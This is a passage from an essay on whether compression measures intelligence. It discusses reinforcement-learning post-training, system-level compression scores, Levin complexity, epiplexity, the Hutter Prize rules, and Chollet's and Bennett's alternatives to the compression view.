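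With 256 attempts, the base and tuned models each solved about 61 per cent of the problems, and a mixture of the two solved 67.5 per cent. The mixture's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the tuned model probably isn't. Judging the tuned model only by its own pass@256 can therefore underestimate how useful its choices are. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning.

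On balance, the experiments suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on small models selects among abilities the model already has. The clearest additions to ability came with help from a teacher. The experiments leave open what much longer training of much larger models can add. Selection still improves performance, since making the right choices at a few decisive points nearly doubled the success rate. Code length gives those points no special weight because it adds up the bits for every token.

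### Can the base model's compression predict the result?

A proponent can accept that post-training worsens compression and still defend compression as a measure of intelligence, by arguing that we should measure the base model because its compression determines how good the tuned model can become. Yuan and colleagues take this position, citing earlier work for the claim that a base model's pretraining loss reliably indicates how its instruction-tuned version will perform. Huang and colleagues also used base models when they found a correlation between compression and benchmark scores.

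The evidence for this reply is mixed. Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a base model could solve in k attempts, the more it solved after reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that the base model matters, but the number of problems solved is not a measure of compression. When they increased the model's size from one to four billion parameters, its scores improved both before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text to the smaller model's training increased the gain substantially. A base model's training data can therefore matter more to the gain than its size, although larger models generally compress better.

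*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) reports a case in which the prediction failed. It compared models from federated pre-training, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. The models differed substantially in perplexity on test text, but most of the differences disappeared after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The setting is narrow, and GLUE's tasks are easy for today's large models, so the result limits the reply without refuting it.

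The measurement claim also has a more general limit, because one base model can have many tuned versions. The ordinary and curriculum-trained models in Cai and colleagues' study started from the same five models, and so from identical compression, yet their average pass@256 differed by 10.3 points. We can't rank the tuned models by how well they compress text themselves either, because that would place most tuned models below their own base models. The measurement claim can hold among base models that receive similar post-training, but it doesn't extend to the finished systems that people use.

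### Can one score a whole system in bits?

Another reply changes what the system has to compress. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) propose a score for a whole agent system, which includes a model and its tools, documents and search procedure. A sender and a receiver share the task description and agree on a test for acceptable results. The score is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver's system to produce a result that passes. If only an exact copy is acceptable, the sender uses arithmetic coding. If many results are acceptable, the sender tries a fixed number of random seeds, which determine the model's random choices, and transmits the index of one that works. If none works, the sender encodes a known result exactly.

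This approach reverses the ranking of the two models in the example with four continuations. Suppose the sender transmits the number of the first attempt that solves the problem. With the best code, this takes 2.43 bits on average for the base model and 0.35 for the tuned one. The tuned model therefore compresses solutions better, even though it compresses human text worse. A proponent can then say that post-training does improve compression when it is measured on the right target.

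Qin and Zhang measured the value of a component as the number of bits it saves.

| What the system had to reproduce | Component added | Bits without it | Bits with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed Wikipedia text, per byte | A tool that reverses lines | 2.877 | 0.742 |
| Moves from Lichess games, per move | A list of the legal moves | 9.828 | 6.545 |
| Hidden parts of a protein | A related protein as a template | 200.65 | 116.80 |
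| Any protein that passes a functional test | Feedback from the test | 402.99 | 27.58 |
| The answer to a question | Relevant documents | 24.46 | 6.17 |

The score has an advantage on very hard tasks. If a tool raises the chance of success from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, an ordinary test will show complete failure both times, but the code length falls by 90 bits. Reproducing the hidden parts of a protein is such a task, since sampling would almost never get them exactly right.

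Some of the numbers are less impressive on inspection. A system given only the rules of chess could encode each move in about 4.9 bits by spreading its probability evenly over the 30 or so legal moves. The system with the list needed 6.545 bits, so its predictions were worse than a random choice among legal moves. It also had to reproduce the moves that people had played, good or bad. In the test of functional proteins, feedback raised the success rate from 68 to 98 per cent. A success takes only about 6 bits under Qin and Zhang's scheme, 5 to name one of 32 attempts and 1 to show which code is in use. A failure takes more than 1,000 bits because the sender must then spell out a whole protein, so almost all of the 375 bits saved come from avoiding failures. A different fallback would have changed the saving.

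The score also leaves out everything the sender and receiver share. If their shared documents included a table of the answers, the messages could be almost empty. The Hutter Prize's rules prevent this. Qin and Zhang accept that a score is meaningful only relative to a chosen set of tasks, test of success and amount of computation, and they regard their small experiments as exploratory.

The most important point for the compression thesis is that the bit counts depend on a test of success. The 2.43 and 0.35 bits in the example are calculated entirely from success rates of 40 and 94 per cent, so they measure success on another scale. Someone must first decide which results are acceptable, just as someone must choose the reward in post-training or in Hutter's measure of intelligence.

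The amount of computation affects the score too. In another experiment, Qin and Zhang's system compressed short stories into summaries from which a model could regenerate a story with the same events. When the sender used the same model but tried 64 summaries for each story instead of one and kept the best, the average code length fell from 292.1 bits to 127.5.

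## Does the claim ignore the cost of computation?

Qin and Zhang's system encoded the same stories in fewer bits when the sender did more computation. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the shortest program that produces the data, not the computation needed to find and run it. Critics object that a theory of intelligence based on this quantity doesn't describe any real learner, because brains and computers have to make their predictions in time to use them.

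Hutter gives an extreme example in the Hutter Prize FAQ. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state, a program could simulate all of it, locate the contest's gigabyte of Wikipedia inside the simulation with about 100 bits of directions, and print it with about 10,000 more bits of code. The program might be only a few kilobytes long, while the current record is about 110 megabytes. The program would contain the laws of physics but no grammar or history, and nobody could run it.

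### A short description that nobody can find

Pseudorandom generators raise the same problem with ordinary software. These programs stretch a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. The programming library Jax, for example, makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key. Cryptographers require that no fast algorithm can distinguish the output from truly random bits, except with a negligible advantage. Fast here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. Equivalently, no fast algorithm can use the bits so far to guess the next one noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes that they do.

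Suppose the generator takes 5,000 bits to write down and expands a 256-bit seed into a one-gigabyte file, or 8 billion bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of the file is then at most 5,256 bits. The Solomonoff mixture would encode the entire file in no more than that, so it would predict almost every bit with near certainty. A fast predictor that doesn't know the seed needs about 8 billion bits. To use the short description, it would have to find the seed, and trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities at a trillion per second would take more than 10⁵⁷ years.

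Predicting and compressing are still equivalent here. Someone who knows the seed can do both, while a fast observer without it can do neither. But the file's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure what the fast observer can learn from it.

### Charging for running time

An obvious repair is to make slow programs count as longer. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time t to the length of the program:

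Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

Levin's Kt complexity of a string x is the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of the length of p in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Each doubling of the running time therefore adds one bit. Hutter considered a penalty of this kind for his compression prize. Thirty days is about 2²¹ seconds, so a program that takes 30 days would be penalized only 21 bits, less than three bytes, more than one that takes a second. He concluded that a practical penalty would have to be much stronger.

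In *The New AI* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber applies a similar idea to prediction. He assumes that some machine generates the data and that this machine, like any other, has limited resources, so data that take a long time to compute should be improbable. Under his Speed Prior, all the data that no method can compute within time t have a total probability of at most a constant divided by t. Unlike the Solomonoff mixture, the Speed Prior is computable, but *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) shows that computing it takes exponential time in general. A variant based on Levin's penalty takes doubly exponential time, although its guarantee is only a logarithmic factor worse than the Solomonoff mixture's when the source is fast to compute.

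More encouragingly, the same work shows that Schmidhuber's version takes only polynomial time on a sequence that a fast program generates. This offers little help with the pseudorandom file, because the result treats the generating program as fixed while the data grow, and the computation can still double with every bit of that program. A 256-bit seed can therefore multiply the computation by 2^256.

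Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, measures only time, counted as the number of steps a nearly shortest program takes to produce the data. A random string is shallow because its shortest program simply prints it, while the result of a long calculation with no shortcut is deep.

These measures fail on the pseudorandom file because the generator runs fast. If it takes 100 steps per bit, it produces the gigabyte in 8 × 10¹¹ steps. Levin complexity adds 40 bits for that, bringing the total to about 5,300. The file is also shallow, since a computer that executes a billion steps per second would generate it in 13 minutes. Finding the seed from the output is the slow part, but the seed adds 256 bits to the formula whether someone chose it or would have to search for it.

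### Can one short program learn everything simple?

The Solomonoff mixture is uncomputable, and Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable predictor comes close to it in both simplicity of definition and generality. In his setting, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes about the next bit, with no limit on time or data. He showed that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n, apart from a constant.

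The proof takes any predictor and constructs a sequence that it always gets wrong. Each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. A program can generate this sequence using only the predictor's code and a short instruction to reverse each guess. So a 1,000-bit predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence that a program of about 1,000 bits can generate. This limit is nearly exact, because a predictor of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits can learn to predict every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate.

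Legg's theorem implies that a powerful predictor must contain a great deal that it did not learn from its data. But another of his results shows that this counts against short, general learning algorithms only for very unusual sequences. If some program produces the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, as almost any practical program would, one small predictor can learn the sequence by brute force. After n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses the first one that matches the sequence so far to predict the next bit. After 100 bits, this already takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. So a short predictor can learn any sequence that a real process could generate, and the obstacle is the time it needs.

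Legg therefore suggested limiting both the process that generates the data and the predictor, and asking how quickly the predictor learns.

### Separating structure from noise for a limited observer

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the observer. They start from the minimum description length rule but allow only programs that can calculate probabilities and produce samples within a time limit T. Let P\* be the program that minimises

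|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the possible data X. The two parts of the minimum get separate names:

S_T(X) = |P\*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

S, the epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), measures the structure that the observer can learn. H, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random to the observer. Uniformly random bits have high H and almost no S. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either.

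For a pseudorandom generator that stretches k bits to n, Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time faces

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c and S ≤ c + nε

Here c is a constant and ε is the negligible advantage a fast algorithm can have in recognising the generator's output. The observer therefore finds about n bits of noise and almost no structure, although the output's ordinary Shannon entropy is only k bits.

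The proof turns any fast model P into a test, which a string of n bits passes if P encodes it in n − t bits or fewer. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can pass, or one in 2ᵗ of all n-bit strings. The generator's output can pass only negligibly more often, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from random bits. A model can therefore save 10 or more bits on only about one output in a thousand. Adding up these limits for every t shows that the average saving is at most about one bit, however long the output is.

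Epiplexity succeeds where Levin complexity fails because it averages over X. The model has to work for any seed, so it can't include a particular one and would have to find the right seed within the time limit. The gigabyte therefore counts as noise when we treat it as one of many possible outputs. If we treat it as a single fixed file instead, the best fast program can include the seed, and all 5,256 bits count as structure. The definition needs a source of data, and for a single corpus such as Wikipedia, someone has to decide what that source is.

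### Measuring epiplexity from a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate the length of the trained model from its training. In a sequential code, the early mistakes add bits that the trained network would not have needed. The sum of those extra bits is the estimate:

S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_final(zᵢ)]

Pᵢ is the network just before it sees item zᵢ. On a graph of loss against training data, S is the area between the curve and its final level. In the earlier coin example, the predictor that had to learn the bias used about 5 bits more than one that already knew it, so it learned about 5 bits from the flips. S is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. S is high only when the loss keeps falling over a long stretch of training.

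This estimate is heuristic because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the model's length. A stricter method trains a second network on text generated by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that text. It is two to ten times slower and usually gives an estimate several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), both methods require too much computation to be used directly as a training signal for a network.

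In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to take a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. Rule 15 produced little apparent randomness and little learnable structure, since the networks soon predicted it perfectly. Rule 30 produced as much apparent randomness as possible and no structure that the networks could learn. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity, which measures learnable structure, was high. The programs for the three rules are almost identical in length and running time, so neither explains the difference.

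Finzi and colleagues also used the method to compare five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity. The images had the least, because more than 99 per cent of their information was unpredictable detail. For larger datasets, they derived a formula from published scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and the amount of training data. With no limit on the network's size, the formula gives about 11 gigabytes of structure for a trillion tokens of text and 0.6 gigabytes for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32 images. They suggest that this difference in structure is why training on text improves so many other abilities.

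### Where did AlphaZero's knowledge come from?

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, which take a few hundred bytes. Its training program is also short, but the finished networks have tens of millions of parameters. Neither Shannon's theory nor Kolmogorov's can easily explain what those parameters contain. In both theories, a deterministic calculation adds essentially no information to its input. The complexity of AlphaZero's networks is at most the length of the rules, the training program and its random seed, so thousands of hours of training would have added almost nothing. A perfect player would contain even less information than AlphaZero, because a short program could search every line of play to the end.

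Finzi and colleagues resolve the puzzle by limiting the time available for computation. Searching every line of play takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board, so a player with minutes per move can't use the short program. Rerunning the training before each move would be nearly as impractical. The player needs the results of the computation in a form that is long but quick to use. In this sense the training created information, just as the generator creates apparent randomness from a seed.

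This seems right as an account of what training achieves, but Finzi and colleagues did not estimate AlphaZero's epiplexity, and they warn elsewhere that the stored size of a network can greatly overstate what it has learned. Their formal definition also uses the best fast program that exists and leaves out the computation needed to find it, although their practical estimates do include training time. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly calls epiplexity a static quantity that leaves out the resources used in learning.

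### The order of the data

In classical information theory, two data items contain the same total information in either order, but the order can matter a great deal to an observer with limited computing power. An observer who has read two large prime numbers can predict their product by multiplying them, but finding the primes from the product may be infeasible. Finzi and colleagues prove that order matters for such observers if one-way permutations exist. These are functions that rearrange the strings of a given length and are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

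They then tested whether networks learn more from the harder order. They trained networks of 1 to 160 million parameters on five billion characters of Lichess games. Some networks read the moves first and then the final position, which they could work out from the moves. Others read the final position first and had to predict the moves that had led to it. The two orders gave similar results with little computation, but with more, the position-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so the networks compressed the games less well but learned more structure from them.

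To test whether that structure was useful elsewhere, the researchers gave 10-million-parameter networks 50,000 examples each of a new task. The two orders led to about the same accuracy on chess puzzles rated above 2000. The position-first network was significantly better at sorting positions into nine classes by Stockfish's evaluation.

This result is awkward for the compression thesis, because the network with the longer code for the same games was the better starting point for one task and no worse for the other. But the format of the tasks may also explain it. The evaluation task presents a position first and requires a prediction about it, which is the format the position-first network was trained on. The puzzles consist of sequences of moves, which suits the other network, and the advantage disappeared on them. Finzi and colleagues themselves stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee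 success on any particular task, since a network can learn a great deal that is irrelevant to it.

They also reanalysed an earlier experiment that trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens of text. In that experiment, favouring the sources on which the loss was falling fastest had led to better scores on seven tasks than ordinary sampling. They estimated that this method also gave higher epiplexity. This fits their theory, but it is a single comparison between two ways of choosing data.

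### The Hutter Prize's limits

The Hutter Prize contest has always limited computation. Under its current rules, a program may use one ordinary processor for about 50 hours, depending on the test machine's speed, with 10 gigabytes of memory, 100 gigabytes of disk space and no graphics processor. The score is the combined size of the compressor and the self-extracting archive, and a new record must improve on the old one by at least 1 per cent.

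The FAQ gives several reasons for limiting computation. With unlimited computation, a contestant could approach the ideal compression by running through all programs, so the prize would reward spending instead of ideas. Memory also costs money. If half of 10,000 entrants had to spend €100 each on an upgrade, they would spend €500,000 in total, the entire prize fund. One successful contestant wrote that the nearest computer with even 512 megabytes was twenty minutes away by bicycle. Hutter excludes graphics processors because they favour methods that do the same operation on many numbers at once. He also notes that "some argue" that the notion of intelligence must include time and memory, but he doesn't commit to that view.

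The limits apply to the compressor as well as the decompressor. Hutter included the compressor because it does the learning, and because a contestant could otherwise do all the work in advance on a supercomputer and submit only the result. Unlike Levin complexity, the contest therefore limits the computation used to find regularities as well as the computation used to apply them. It doesn't limit the years people spend tuning their programs. The limits also affect the outcome. The Hutter Prize website lists the 2024 record-holder as using 95 per cent of the permitted memory and 99 per cent of the permitted time.

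In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a 2026 essay, Gwern Branwen argues that the contest's rules now exclude the methods by which AI improves. The essay's example is a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 more bits, or 0.00125 bytes, on every byte of text. These savings offset the extra terabyte only after 10¹² / 0.00125 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes, or about 800 terabytes, of text. On the contest's single gigabyte, the model would save 1.25 megabytes.

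The sequential code gives Hutter a partial answer, because it allows a contestant to submit an untrained network. The FAQ reports that large transformers have produced the shortest codes for the contest's text this way but are too slow to qualify. Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark also adds the decompressor's size to the score, and Branwen notes that a transformer of 56 million parameters, trained on a single graphics processor, overtook the leading conventional compressor there. For a network of that size, the obstacle was the limit on computation, not the inclusion of the program's length in the score. But a network trained on only one gigabyte can't learn what today's models learn from far larger collections, and Branwen's arithmetic still applies to those models.

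The essay proposes to score systems on text that doesn't exist yet. Organisers would freeze each entry, then later test it on new Wikipedia edits, allowing a fixed amount of computation for predictions. Since nobody can memorise future text, the program's size would no longer need to count. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for bits saved beyond them. These rules would let large models compete, but they wouldn't limit the computation used for training. Branwen expects scale to help less than usual, because a bigger model that only repeats the champion's predictions scores nothing. A laboratory that could afford a better model would still have an advantage, which Hutter's rules are meant to prevent.

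### Does a time limit rescue the claim?

A proponent can restate the thesis to say that intelligence is the ability to compress well with limited resources. This refinement is reasonable, and Hutter's contest already limits resources. It answers the objection about the pseudorandom file, because failing to compress a file that no fast observer could compress doesn't show a lack of intelligence. It also accounts for what AlphaZero gains from training. But this is a different claim, and it loses some of what made the original attractive.

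No fast predictor can match the Solomonoff mixture's guarantee, which covers every computable source. Legg constructs a sequence that a given predictor fails on by reversing each of its guesses. He notes that this also works when the measure of complexity includes computation time, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is almost as fast to generate as the predictor is to run, so a better predictor has to be better on particular kinds of data.

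Rankings can also change with the time allowed. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead directly, and others to write out 16 states on the way. With little computation, the direct networks achieved the shorter total description by learning patterns that move and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply. These networks had learned less structure, probably because they had learned the rule itself and had time to apply it, so they didn't need the patterns.

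Someone therefore has to decide how many bits a given amount of computing time is worth. Levin's formula adds one bit for each doubling of running time, Hutter's rules ignore running time up to 50 hours and disqualify anything slower, and Branwen would limit computation during prediction but not during training. These choices can rank the same systems differently, and the theory of compression doesn't determine which is right.

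## Is learning new tasks quickly something other than compressing a fixed corpus?

The Hutter Prize lets people spend years tuning a program to compress one gigabyte of text, and its FAQ encourages compressors specialised for that file. Hutter argues that the file contains about as much non-visual knowledge as an average adult has, and that tuning a program to it therefore means tuning it to exceed people in a human environment. The AI researcher François Chollet would call the result skill rather than intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, including ones its developers didn't anticipate.

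### Chollet's formula

Chollet made this definition precise in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E)]

The average runs over the scope, the set of tasks on which we want to compare systems. For each task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the value we attach to it. C is a curriculum, a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. G stands for generalisation difficulty, P for priors and E for experience.

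The last three come from the same theory that Hutter uses. Let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. Let s be the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and t the shortest program that performs perfectly during training. Then

G = K(s | t, system at the start) / K(s)

P = [K(s) − K(s | system at the start)] / K(s)

E = Σ [K(s | system now) − K(s | system now, new data)] / K(s)

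P is the share of the solution that the system contained before training. E is the relevant information that the system received and didn't already have, summed over the steps of training. G is the share of the solution still missing given both the system's built-in knowledge and the shortest program for the training.

Suppose s is 1,000 bits long, two systems both start with 200 of the relevant bits, and 300 bits are missing from t and the built-in knowledge together. Then P is 0.2 and G is 0.3. The first system absorbs all relevant information the first time it sees it and solves the task after receiving the other 800 bits. With both weights set to 1, it scores 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.3. The second system overlooks a lot, has to see it again, and receives 1,800 relevant bits before it solves the task. It scores 0.3 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.15, although both systems end up with the same skill.

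ARC Prize, which runs contests based on Chollet's puzzles, gives the practical reason for dividing by P + E. With unlimited priors or training data, developers can "buy" skill for a system that generalises poorly. The division also limits the score. In the example, a system that needs all 1,000 bits can score at most 0.3, even if it wastes nothing. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but disputes most of the rest.

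The numerator separates Chollet from the compression thesis. If the shortest program for the training also solves the test, G is zero and the task adds nothing to the score, no matter how hard that program was to find. In the example, both systems got the 300 missing bits from details in their training data. Those details didn't affect training performance, so t left them out, and a learner that kept only t would have failed.

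A proponent of compression can fairly object that this settles the matter by definition. Chollet gives no credit for tasks on which the shortest account of the past is good enough, so we can't use his measure to learn how common such tasks are. His formula, like Kolmogorov complexity, is also uncomputable and ignores computing time. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to the efficiency of acquiring skills, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

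### The child and the investor

Chollet once believed that cognition is compression. As a teenager he was influenced by Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence*, which describes the mind as a hierarchy of prediction modules. In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Measures of Intelligence*, he explained why he had given up this view. He asks us to imagine a ten-year-old child and the shortest program that would have guided the child's behaviour optimally through ten years of pleasures, pains, rewards and punishments. That program would be useless for the next seventy years, because it would leave out everything that had not yet mattered, some of which will matter later.

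Chollet makes the same point about investing. The shortest strategy that would have done well over the past twenty years might be to buy Apple shares and then, for the last few years, Tesla shares. A sensible investor instead holds a balanced portfolio, including shares that have done badly so far, because nobody knows what will happen next. He thinks children's play and curiosity are also a hedge against an uncertain future, since children remember all kinds of apparently useless things. He concludes that compression is a tool of cognition, useful for keeping models simple, and that such hedging is "antagonistic to compression".

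Chollet's argument is convincing about the program he describes, but that program compresses behaviour rather than observations. A ten-year-old who has never crossed a road alone could have behaved optimally without knowing anything about traffic, so the shortest program for the child's behaviour leaves traffic out. A lossless code for everything the child has seen would have to include every car. Hutter's contest requires lossless compression, and its FAQ defends this partly on Chollet's own grounds, saying that storing what looks like noise today "allows future reconsideration". Chollet could answer that storing information isn't yet intelligence, and that no brain could keep everything. The FAQ itself says human brains are probably lossy compressors.

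### Keeping more than one program

The argument's other weakness is that it concerns a single program. Committing to one explanation is risky even in very simple cases. Suppose that a coin lands tails ten times in a row. Encoding the record takes no bits under the hypothesis that the coin always lands tails, and 10 bits under the hypothesis that it is fair. If both hypotheses take about equally long to state, the minimum description length rule selects "always tails". *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a case of this kind, in which Bayes' rule with a suitable prior selects the fair coin instead.

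If fair coins were 1,024 times as common as coins that always land tails, the two hypotheses would be equally likely after the ten tosses. A predictor that averages over both then gives tails a probability of 0.75 on the next toss. If the coin lands heads, the averaging predictor needs 2 bits to encode the result. The predictor that used only the "always tails" hypothesis has an infinite code length, because it gave heads a probability of zero.

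The Solomonoff mixture does this with every program. Suppose one program describes the child's world as it has been for ten years, and another, 20 bits longer, predicts the same ten years followed by a change. Both fit the past equally well, so the mixture keeps both and gives the longer one about a millionth of the weight of the shorter. If the change comes, the shorter program fails and the mixture relies on the longer one instead, which adds about 20 bits to its total prediction loss.

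Chollet's balanced portfolio obeys the same inequality as the mixture. An investor who divides her money equally among 16 shares and then leaves it alone ends with at least a sixteenth of what the best share would have earned her, a loss of at most four doublings. Likewise, a predictor that gives 16 models equal weight needs at most 4 bits more than the best of them. The best universal compressor known to theory is itself a hedge, so hedging doesn't conflict with compression in general.

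This reply works better for the ideal compressor than for real ones. Nobody can compute the Solomonoff mixture, and training a neural network normally produces one set of parameters rather than a mixture. A loss of 20 bits is also small only for a predictor, because an agent that gives a coming change a probability of one in a million may do something irreversible before the change happens.

Chollet said more in favour of short programs in June 2024, in a conversation with Patel titled *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*. They discussed grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples starts, after much more training, to answer new ones correctly. Chollet called this an instance of the minimum description length principle, the idea that the shortest program generalises best. He also said that language models generalise to some degree "because they have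 to compress", since a limited number of parameters forces them to build new programs out of old parts. When Patel asked why this process shouldn't continue up to general intelligence, Chollet answered that a network is a smooth curve fitted to data and can only generalise to cases near that data.

In March 2026 Chollet discussed his new laboratory, Ndea, on Lightcone, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator. According to Summify's summary of the interview, *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, Ndea looks for the shortest symbolic model of its data, and Chollet thinks that general intelligence might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large knowledge base. This is consistent with what he said in 2020 if the code is short and the knowledge base keeps what has been useless so far. He now agrees with the proponents that short programs are worth finding,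 but disagrees that the compressed size of a fixed body of data measures intelligence.

### The weakest hypothesis

The AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett argues, more radically, that shortness is the wrong thing to look for. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he recommends choosing the hypothesis that gives the right decisions in all known cases and otherwise rules out the least. He calls this weakness and measures it by counting the possibilities a hypothesis allows. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica use the same criterion in *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) to decide how an agent should recognise the effects of an intervention, and explain that the weakest candidate "leaves the most room for later refinement".

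A child who has burnt a hand on the stove twice could adopt the rule "never touch anything in the kitchen" or the rule "never touch the top of a stove that is switched on or still cooling". Either would have prevented both burns. The first rule is shorter, but the second is weaker because it forbids less. When the child later has to wash dishes, only the second rule still works, since the first forbids touching them.

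Bennett's proof assumes that every way of extending a task to new cases is equally likely. Each extra possibility that a hypothesis forbids then has an even chance of being needed. A hypothesis that forbids ten of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving, and one that forbids three has a 1 in 8 chance. A hypothesis's length doesn't affect these odds. Under this assumption, no other criterion can do at least as well as weakness (forbidding as little as possible) on every task and better on some. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest hypotheses generalised between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest.

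The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Solomonoff assumed nearly the opposite, that worlds with short descriptions are more probable, and neither assumption follows from the data. Physics and grammar do have short descriptions, so a proponent of compression can argue that Solomonoff's assumption has the better record. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, accepts that simple hypotheses usually generalise well in practice but denies that simplicity is the cause. A hypothesis's length depends on the language used to state it, and he argues that processes such as natural selection favour languages that can state weak, versatile rules briefly. If the family had a single word for a stove that can burn, the child's second rule would be about as short as the first.

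This explains why the two criteria often agree, but it doesn't show which to follow when they conflict. Weakness also depends on the agent's vocabulary, which determines what possibilities there are to count. Bennett's results are also about picking one hypothesis, as the minimum description length rule does, whereas the mixture combines many. The mixture still favours short programs, so it would give the kitchen rule more weight until the dishes needed washing.

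### What slow learning costs in bits

Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, illustrates learning speed with a Moon landing. A neural network trained to choose the launch parameters would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, while people who have worked out the physics need one or a few. Code length can reflect this difference, because each poor early prediction in a sequential code adds bits. How strongly it does so depends on what share of the total those bits make up.

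Two hypothetical learners each use 8 bits per item until they learn the pattern and 1 bit per item afterwards. The fast one needs 100 items to learn it and the slow one needs 1,000. Over 10,000 items, the fast learner uses 100 × 8 + 9,900 × 1 = 10,700 bits and the slow one uses 17,000. A third learner needs 10,000 items to learn the pattern but then predicts slightly better than the others, at 0.99 bits per item.

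| Learner | Items needed to learn | Bits per item afterwards | Total for 10,000 items | Total for 10 million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 1 | 10,700 | 10,000,700 |
| Slow | 1,000 | 1 | 17,000 | 10,007,000 |
| Very slow | 10,000 | 0.99 | 80,000 | 9,970,100 |

The slow learner always uses 6,300 bits more than the fast one. Over 10,000 items that is 59 per cent more, but over 10 million items it is about 0.06 per cent, far less than the 1 per cent improvement that a new Hutter Prize record requires. After about 7 million items, the very slow learner overtakes the fast one and stays first, although it needed a hundred times as much experience. The compressed size of a large corpus therefore barely reflects how efficiently a system learns, which is what Chollet wants to measure.

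Hutter knows that sequential coding makes a learner look worse than testing it after training would, because its early predictions are poor. In the FAQ, he accepts this drawback in exchange for a comparison that nobody can cheat. For Chollet, those early predictions would be the interesting part. Many of the best-known results about language models and compression leave them out, because the researchers measured networks that had finished training.

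Publishing the whole learning curve instead of the total would help, but the curve can be misread. The area between the curve and its final level, which Finzi and colleagues use to estimate epiplexity, is 700 bits for the fast learner and 7,000 for the slow one. By that estimate, the slow learner learned ten times as much structure, but here both learned the same pattern.

### Does sequential compression include fast learning?

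Hutter's FAQ makes the more ambitious claim that sequential compression "subsumes" few-shot learning (from a handful of examples), transfer learning (using one task to help with another), continual learning and several other fields of research. The ideal compressor finds every regularity in the data, so it must do at least as well as any specialised method that works by finding regularities. Conversely, any method that improves prediction in one of these settings can improve a compressor.

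The calculation shifts in Hutter's favour if the data keep introducing new things to learn. If the 10 million items are divided into 1,000 subjects of 10,000 items each, and both learners have to start afresh with each subject, the fast learner needs 10.7 million bits and the slow one 17 million. The gap is again 59 per cent, and it no longer shrinks as the corpus grows. If the slow learner improves, so that after the first subject it needs only 50 items to learn each new one, its total falls to about 10.36 million bits, which is less than the fast learner's. Both quick learning and learning how to learn can therefore shorten a sequential code.

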